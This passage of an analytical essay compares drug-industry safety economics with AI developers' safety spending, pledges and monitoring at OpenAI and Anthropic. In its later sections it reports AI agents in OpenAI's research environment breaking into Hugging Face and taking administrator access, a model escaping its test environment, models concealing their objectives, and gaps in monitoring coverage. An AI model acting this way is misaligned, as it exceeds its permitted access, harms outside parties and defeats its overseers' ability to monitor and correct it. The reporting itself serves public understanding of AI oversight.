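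Price and inspection probably both matter. Indian factories get advance notice of inspections whether they make old drugs or new ones, so notice alone wouldn't explain why the older drugs did worse. But a factory can more easily save money by lowering quality if it knows when inspectors are coming. The reports of harm are imperfect, since a patient who falls ill after taking a drug may be ill for another reason. That should affect American and Indian drugs about equally, however, because few doctors or patients know where a drug is made.

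Buyers of AI models are in a similar position to buyers of generic drugs. They can quickly compare prices and speed, but they can't easily tell how thoroughly a developer has tested for rare and dangerous behaviour. Developers are probably under the most pressure to save on these tests when customers regard their models as interchangeable. A well-funded developer could use its reserves to pay for careful testing, or to cut prices and put more pressure on its competitors.

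### Vioxx and a company that could afford to find out

Merck had none of these companies' disadvantages. It was one of the world's largest drug makers, with steady profits and many products, and its painkiller Vioxx was patented and had no generic competitors. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999.

In 2000, a Merck trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found heart attacks in 0.4% of those who took Vioxx and 0.1% of those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck said that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does, and that Vioxx did no harm. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Merck was right. Information about the heart attacks went onto the Vioxx label in 2002, and sales continued at about $2.5 billion a year.

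The answer came from a trial that Merck had designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. This trial had a placebo group, and after 18 months the patients taking Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. It estimated the financial impact at $2.5 billion, according to a USA Today headline from that day listed in *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls*. In 2007, it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

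Merck admitted no fault and maintained that it had acted responsibly throughout. It said that it had given the 2000 results to the FDA and published them, that its earlier placebo trials had shown no extra risk, and that it withdrew Vioxx within days of learning that the drug did increase risk. Critics replied that after 2000 Merck should have quickly run a large trial designed to measure the heart risk.

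Merck could certainly have paid for a trial. The average Phase III trial cost $86 million, less than two weeks of Vioxx sales, and Merck could have afforded one ten times as expensive. However, it had a lot to lose if the result was bad. Guedj and Scharfstein's argument about large companies applies to early drug candidates that executives can easily replace. But Vioxx brought in about a tenth of Merck's revenue, and a company with many products can be as reluctant to abandon its bestseller as a small company is to abandon its only drug.

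The settlement was large, but it was less than two years of Vioxx sales, and Merck had ample assets to pay it. So Shavell's judgment-proof problem doesn't explain the delay. A better explanation is that the first evidence was ambiguous and Merck had a plausible reason to think its drug was safe. AI developers will often be tempted to delay too, because they can usually attribute a worrying test result to a flaw in the test.

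### Approval before sale

Drug companies can't sell a medicine until the FDA has accepted their evidence and approved the factory that makes it. Inspectors then return about every two years. This system stops many of the bad decisions that companies make under financial pressure from harming the public.

The system has clear weaknesses. Patients may take a medicine for much longer than its trials lasted, and the danger of Vioxx became clear only in a long trial. Inspectors can also get too comfortable. In a 2017 study that Ball describes in The Conversation, the FDA's factory ratings helped predict later recalls only if the inspector had never visited the factory before. Ball and colleagues calculated that sending a new inspector each time would cost the FDA less than $1 million a year. Outside evaluators who repeatedly test models for the same few AI developers may need to rotate too, though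 few people have the skills to replace them.

American law doesn't require frontier AI developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The drug studies' numbers are therefore hard to apply to AI, because every company in them had to meet the same minimum standard. An indebted drug company could save money on training or maintenance, but it couldn't skip Phase III trials. The studies measure how debt, cash and competition affect the choices that the rules leave open. Without those rules, a company short of money could cut much more, and one with plenty of money could sell a product that it would otherwise have had to keep testing. Customers who knew that no regulator had checked the product might also be more suspicious, which would give companies some reason to be careful. No company in these studies was in that position, so the studies don't show which effect would be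 larger.

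## OpenAI: safety pledges as funding grew

OpenAI has set most of its own safety rules because no American regulator has to approve its models before release. These rules are promises that it could later change. The company has gone from relying on donations to preparing what could be one of the largest share sales in history, so we can compare its promises and actions at very different levels of funding.

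| Date | Money | Legal form | Main safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | Donors pledged $1 billion | Non-profit | A 2018 charter promising to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead |
| 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | Capped-profit company controlled by the non-profit | The charter, with the mission ahead of investors' returns |
| 2023 | More from Microsoft, reportedly $10 billion | Unchanged | The Superalignment pledge (July) and the first Preparedness Framework (December) |
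| Spring 2025 | Up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, at a $300 billion valuation | Unchanged | A revised Preparedness Framework |
| October 2025 | A recapitalisation that left Microsoft with about 27% | Public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation | A foundation committee with the power to stop a release |
| 2026 | A valuation of $852 billion by June and a target of $1.25 trillion by December | Unchanged | The White House Accord and the first outside assessors working inside the company |

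The non-profit received only about $130 million of the $1 billion donors had pledged, far too little to train large models. Creating a capped-profit company let it raise money from investors while limiting their returns, which were capped at 100 times their investment for the first investors. The 2025 recapitalisation removed the caps and gave investors ordinary shares. As a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. To win consent from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI also agreed that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety matters.

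Legal control can be hard to use. In November 2023, the non-profit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The staff rebelled, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. The board hadn't given safety as its reason, but a board that wanted to stop a dangerous release could face the same revolt. Its power to dismiss the chief executive is much weaker once employees own valuable shares and a rich investor is willing to hire them.

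### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to that. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

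Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. The wording also tied the promise to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, before it grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalent chips to 1.7 million. If the first figure is roughly what it had secured when it made the pledge, keeping the promise would have required this much:

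| Meaning of the pledge | Chips for the team | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2023 | Share, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 20,000 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 5% in each year | 5,000 | 5% | 0.3% |

The shares would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even so, a pledge that sounded like a fifth of the company's compute could have shrunk to about 1% within two and a half years without OpenAI breaking its word. A team that kept 1% to 2% of OpenAI's growing total would have had 17,000 to 34,000 chips by the end of 2025. Safety researchers at a fast-growing company should probably ask for a small share of its future compute instead of a large share of what it has today.

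OpenAI wasn't short of money when it refused the team's requests, but chips were scarce and the team needed someone powerful to argue for its share. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the team's co-leader, had filled that role, but he voted to fire Altman and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage got worse after that, while another said it had existed from the start. Company politics may explain some of the refusals, but a public pledge should protect a team from such politics.

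Sutskever and the other co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman had already replied to Leike in public, saying that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each model. They planned to emphasize testing models in development over theories about controlling future ones. That choice is defensible, and safety research at OpenAI continued after it disbanded one team. But the choice doesn't explain the missing compute, and OpenAI has not published its own figure for how much the team received.

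Outsiders learned about the shortage from people who risked a great deal by talking. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit documents. Such a threat becomes more effective as a company's value rises, because employees have more to lose. For a while, OpenAI's growth may have made it harder for the public to learn about its safety work from the people who knew most about it.

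### From six months of testing to a few days

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing. Testers had only days for o3, a newer model that was better at reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests were less thorough and lacked resources. They also said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

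One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. OpenAI could afford many more testers in 2025 than in 2023, so a lack of money can't explain the shorter testing time. The case resembles the protein races, where competition shortened projects. However, the reports come from anonymous insiders at one company and cover only a few models.

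OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports. This could be true, because if computers can run a thousand tests at once, a week of testing in 2025 might include more checks than six months did in 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A release that differs little from the previous one should need fewer new tests.

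However, automated tests mostly find the problems their designers had in mind. A biologist trying to get dangerous help from a model may need weeks to find an approach that works, no matter how much computing power OpenAI has. OpenAI says it still uses experts for closer investigations, but it doesn't publish how many hours they get for each release.

OpenAI has also tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it continues to develop. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Settling this would require comparing test results for both versions.

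### A safety rule that depends on rivals

Four days after Semafor's report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The framework covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. If a model reaches the High level, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, where a model could create new routes to severe harm, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

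The revision added an exception under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger in the world has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning resembles Polborn's 2025 model, where being stricter than a rival makes nobody safer. If a dangerous capability is already available from a careless rival, withholding it protects few people. But if each developer's models can independently cause a disaster, as in Jensen and colleagues' main case, a second loosely protected model adds to the danger. The third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and would do so while losing customers to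 the rival.

The 2025 exception also differs from the 2018 charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop racing if a careful rival was ahead. The exception lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in response to a careless rival. The two could both apply in different situations, but the exception protects OpenAI's business, which the company would have lost by keeping the earlier promise.

Critics also objected to other changes, including the removal of persuasion from the framework, which Fortune (2025) described as replacing mandatory tests for political disinformation with voluntary ones. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other policies, including limits on political campaigning. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better, partly because it deals with badly behaved models that a company uses internally. But the same review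 found that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running in OpenAI's research environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and gained administrator access to several of its computer clusters. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company to ask about the attack before realising on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

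OpenAI disclosed this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and said that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret. A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its restricted test environment.

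The investigation found faults in OpenAI's practices as well as in the model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the agents' behaviour had developed more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's monitoring had focused on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover all training and use of models with access to tools. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the model's behaviour and publish their own report.

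Six months of testing before release would not have prevented this, because there was no release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point to argue that outsiders need to examine models throughout development. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, has an interest in the conclusion, but the facts support it. The 2025 framework's main requirement also applied before release, and the framework required full safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level.

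As a developer grows, danger can therefore increase before customers see anything. Extra compute allows more experiments with more capable agents, and any of these experiments can affect outsiders. Safety measures can also hinder the victims. The Record reports that usage rules on AI models blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation, so the company turned to a model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions.

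### Slower training and closer monitoring

OpenAI's response delayed its work as well as costing it money. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while the company looked for evidence that it could proceed safely. Many other experiments stayed paused until they met stricter security rules, and OpenAI moved safety research to the secure systems first.

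The company had a second reason to slow down. On August 7, it had determined that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that it was "a good time to slow down" and that OpenAI had moved a lot of compute to alignment research and monitoring.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its more capable models, and for every use of Astra with tools. Automated systems look for signs of trouble, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. This 20% is different from the one in the Superalignment pledge, but the amount of computing power is substantial and grows automatically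 as OpenAI runs more models.

In October, METR reported that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's stronger internal agents had been eligible for monitoring and that the monitoring system had several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Also in October, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

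It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up. On September 10, about a month after deciding that Astra might be at the Critical level, the company unveiled an Astra-based version of ChatGPT for financial firms. Boeing was also able to stop for safety when the delay was short. Holding back the largest run could be a greater sacrifice, depending on the length of the delay.

Altman has also cited safety as a reason to delay OpenAI's initial public offering (IPO). The company filed confidentially for one in June, when its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). A private company does not have to explain a slow quarter to the stock market. But weak investor demand may also have contributed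 to the delay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but cut this to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion because interest fell short.

### Outside assessors and the foundation's money

OpenAI has opened more of its work to outsiders as it has grown. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company used independent experts to check its claims about models' capabilities and safeguards. A year later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring.

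Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may tell the public about the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Both arrangements let outsiders see the stages where the Hugging Face incident began, though Apollo's part is only two person-years of work.

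Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments and the choice of assessors, but argues that the assessments fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised on September 12. Altman made that promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic. So rivalry seems to have pushed OpenAI towards shorter tests in 2025 and more outside scrutiny in 2026. The effect may have differed because customers reward early releases, while politicians and the public were paying close attention to safety in September 2026.

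At the recapitalisation, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. The announcement gave no timetable and did not divide the sum between the two purposes, so the amount for safety could be very large or modest. OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI says this helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $7.5 million every 80 minutes. The comparison mostly shows how little money independent alignment research receives.

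The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success. It held about 26% of the company after the recapitalisation. Later fundraising will have diluted that stake, but 26% would be worth about $220 billion at the June 2026 valuation. Growth therefore gives the foundation more to spend on safety, but it also means that the foundation, whose committee can stop a release, would lose billions if doing so hurt the company's value.

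### What rose and what fell

OpenAI's safety effort has almost certainly grown in absolute terms. If it spends $50 billion a year on compute and the models it monitors account for only 2% of that compute, monitoring them would cost about $200 million a year. If they account for 10%, it would cost $1 billion. OpenAI had nothing on that scale in 2023, when its team for controlling future AI struggled to get chips.

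The share of OpenAI's compute that goes to safety presumably rose in August 2026, when the company moved compute to alignment and monitoring. Nobody outside the company knows what the share was before then or whether it is now higher than in 2023.

Testing time per release fell sharply between GPT-4 and o3, if the press reports are right. The slowdown around Astra doesn't clearly reverse this, since OpenAI spent much of the delay securing its own research systems. Time before release is also becoming a poorer measure of care, because some of the danger now arises before a model is released.

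OpenAI's voluntary commitments became weaker or more flexible between 2018 and 2025. The Superalignment pledge lapsed, and the Preparedness Framework gained an exception that applies when rivals are careless. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is changing the framework again because models are approaching dangers it had treated as distant. Meanwhile, OpenAI's legal obligations became stricter. The attorneys general obtained conditions on how OpenAI governs itself, and in 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. None of these obligations sets how much OpenAI must spend on safety or how long it must test.

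Money alone doesn't explain either trend. OpenAI cut its testing time when it was richer than ever, which counts against the idea that a well-funded developer will naturally take more care. Its largest known increase in safety effort came after its agents had attacked another company and its next model had shown signs of Critical capability. Funding made that increase affordable but doesn't seem to have prompted it.

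OpenAI has not published its total spending on safety, the number of people who work on it, or the share of compute that goes to alignment research, testing and monitoring. It reports the compute used for monitoring only relative to that used by the monitored models, which it doesn't disclose. Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving out all of this. In November 2026, OpenAI released data on how its models' ability to predict text had improved over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Competitors can probably learn more from that data than they could from a yearly total for safety compute.

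## Anthropic: a safety-focused developer at very large scale

Anthropic has published an estimate of the share of its research compute that goes to safety, while OpenAI keeps its own share private. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and they say it exists to make AI development safer. Its spending now rivals OpenAI's, so it is the best test of whether a developer that sets out to be careful stays careful as it grows.

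### Building dangerous models to make them safer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic says it builds AI despite this risk partly because safety researchers need to work closely with frontier models. It made this argument in an early essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, and repeats it in a more recent research agenda. Weak models can't carry out long deceptions or coordinated cyberattacks, so researchers can't use them to learn how to prevent these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying such dangers in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

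Amodei also expects a careful leading company to raise standards at other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and may have to match its practices to attract good staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

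Critics reply that Anthropic is one more competitor and that its growth gives rivals a reason to hurry. In Gan's model, a third racing lab makes a catastrophe more likely. But the model leaves out the main benefit Amodei describes, which is that rivals copy a careful lab's practices.

There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months later. In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access after Anthropic had done the same. OpenAI might have taken similar steps anyway, since governments were asking for safety policies in 2023 and the company had reason to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face incident in 2026. Competition for staff also rewards only the practices that candidates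 hear about, so a careful test that a company keeps secret doesn't help it recruit.

### $131 billion in hand, about $800 billion in commitments

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document that American companies publish before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had by then raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

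Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. It still reported an $80 billion loss. Tully explains that most of this was an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. A similar charge may explain much of the $23.3 billion third-quarter loss, which was too large for computing costs to account for. Anthropic is therefore in much better financial health than its losses suggest.

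Anthropic's future obligations are much larger than its cash, though estimates differ because people count different contracts. Kahn (2026) separates cloud services from chip leases in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | Cloud computing | At least $475 billion |
| Tully | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment | $630 billion |
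| Kahn | Cloud computing and chip leases | Up to $750 billion |
| Mowshowitz | Compute commitments | About $800 billion |

Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the contracts Tully counts, by value, so it owes roughly $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Tully expects the share sale to raise another $100 billion, but Anthropic would still need about half of the $441 billion from future sales or new investors.

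Anthropic's revenue lets it easily afford more safety researchers, but its rapid growth makes delay expensive. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If sales would otherwise keep growing at that rate, a delay that held them flat for one quarter would cost $7.6 billion in that quarter alone.

### Who could make Anthropic slow down

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two further arrangements that limit what shareholders can demand. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders will jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

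Outside investors therefore can't vote to make Anthropic move faster, although they can sell their shares and make it harder for the company to raise money. The trustees also have less money at stake than OpenAI's foundation, which would lose billions if it stopped a release and the company's value fell. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and he thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. OpenAI's staff forced the return of a chief executive the board had fired, and Anthropic's employees could have similar reasons to resist a costly pause. For now, the company's caution depends mainly on its founders.

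In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which few companies do. Nolan reports that the company also expects its models to do more of its safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". The company adds that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe, which supports the earlier point about the limits of insurance.

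Mowshowitz thinks the filing still understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei has named the same process as his first reason for wanting the industry to slow down.

Anthropic has given up business on principle at least once. It refused to give the American government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic is challenging the designation, with mixed results in court so far. Having other customers probably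 made it easier to refuse. But the dispute was over how the government could use its models, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would let rivals get ahead on principle.

### Six per cent of research compute

In the one week that Anthropic's figure covers, July 13 to 20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of the compute that went to AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research used about 12%. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is easier to verify than most other research inputs.

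The 6% excludes the compute used to serve customers. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so research took about 80% of the total. If the July week was typical, safety work used just under 5% of all the company's compute, worth about $580 million over the six months. That is more than the $433 million Anthropic spent on all compute in 2023. The absolute amount of safety effort has almost certainly grown a great deal, even if its share of compute has fallen.

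The figure also depends on what counts as safety. Suppose 6% of research compute goes to work that only makes models safer, and another 10% to work that makes them both safer and more useful, such as training them to admit mistakes. The safety share is then 6% or 16%, depending on whether the second kind counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count all of the second kind as capability research. They would also put systems that screen customers' requests for misuse in a separate category, so a developer could improve those systems without changing its safety share.

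In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer a strict definition, because companies could otherwise relabel their work to get around a limit. They accept that no definition will exactly match what speeds up AI. A strict definition makes sense for enforcing a limit, but it may understate how much a developer does for safety.

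Compute is also only one measure of effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models. A team that studies how a model reaches its answers might have many people but use few chips. The share of staff working on safety could therefore be well above 6%, and Amodei's claim that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks could still be true.

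One week of data can't show whether the safety share is rising or falling. If a large training run was using half of Anthropic's research compute that week, and the chips went to customers when it ended, the safety share would jump from 6% to 12% without any new safety work. Anthropic's September post included no earlier figure to compare with July's. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers publish their compute use regularly, such as every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. A year of these reports would show whether safety work was keeping up with growth.

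### AI agents as safety researchers

Anthropic now uses some of its compute to run AI agents that do safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on one open-ended safety problem. They proposed ideas, ran tests and shared their findings. After a combined 800 hours, they had closed 97% of the performance gap Anthropic had asked them to reduce, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

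The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, so the comparison was uneven. But the computing cost only about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour, and the agents could have finished in four days. A developer with plenty of compute can buy a lot of research quickly for problems of this kind.

An experiment in August covered more kinds of failure. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

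Researchers could already measure all ten failures, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. If a model hides its aims well enough to pass every test, the agents have no score to improve. Anthropic warns investors that this kind of concealment may become more common. Methods that work on small models may also fail on much larger ones. And if the agents are misaligned, they could produce safety research that looks good but doesn't work.

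The August experiment supports only part of the case for building frontier models. The models with the failures were small and open, so a university could have studied them. The agents doing the research had to be highly capable, but outsiders can rent such agents, and many research groups can afford $18,000. Owning a frontier model matters more for studying how training produces bad behaviour, or for examining models that a company hasn't released. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's research environment, where outsiders would have needed OpenAI's permission to study them. Independent researchers with enough access could also do some of this work, without adding another developer to the race.

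### Capability progress at twice the speed

The same kind of automation also speeds up work on stronger models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. IT之家 reports that Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A weakness of this estimate is that Claude itself studied the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of the work AI had done.

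In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

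The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of the speedup as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

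People disagree about how much of the speed-up came from extra compute. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises one possible explanation for an earlier jump in capability, from the model Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusual amount and been unable to keep doing so, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic, which credited the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, but also named extra compute as a likely factor.

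According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance, instead of 1.9 times. METR also thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. So extra compute and human research may explain much of the early jump, and AI assistance may explain most of the acceleration since.

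Compute still matters. The earlier pace of progress already reflected fast growth in Anthropic's compute, so compute could explain a faster pace only if that growth increased further. The AI agents also run on chips, and they used 12% of research compute in the July week if we count all AI-driven research. Money can therefore speed up progress by paying for AI agents to do research as well as for larger models.

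Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for the speed of safety research. If that speed has also doubled, Anthropic's safety work may be keeping up with capability; otherwise the gap is growing, even though safety research has far more compute than in 2023. The April and August experiments suggest that some safety work has sped up greatly, but they cover the kind of problem that is easiest to automate.

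The public can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions covered confidential information that could speed up other developers. Both a developer worried about a race and one that wants to stay ahead would have good reason to keep such information secret.

### What outside review has changed

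Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks its models are safe enough. METR (2026) had earlier criticized the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion, largely because of other evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. In one case, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

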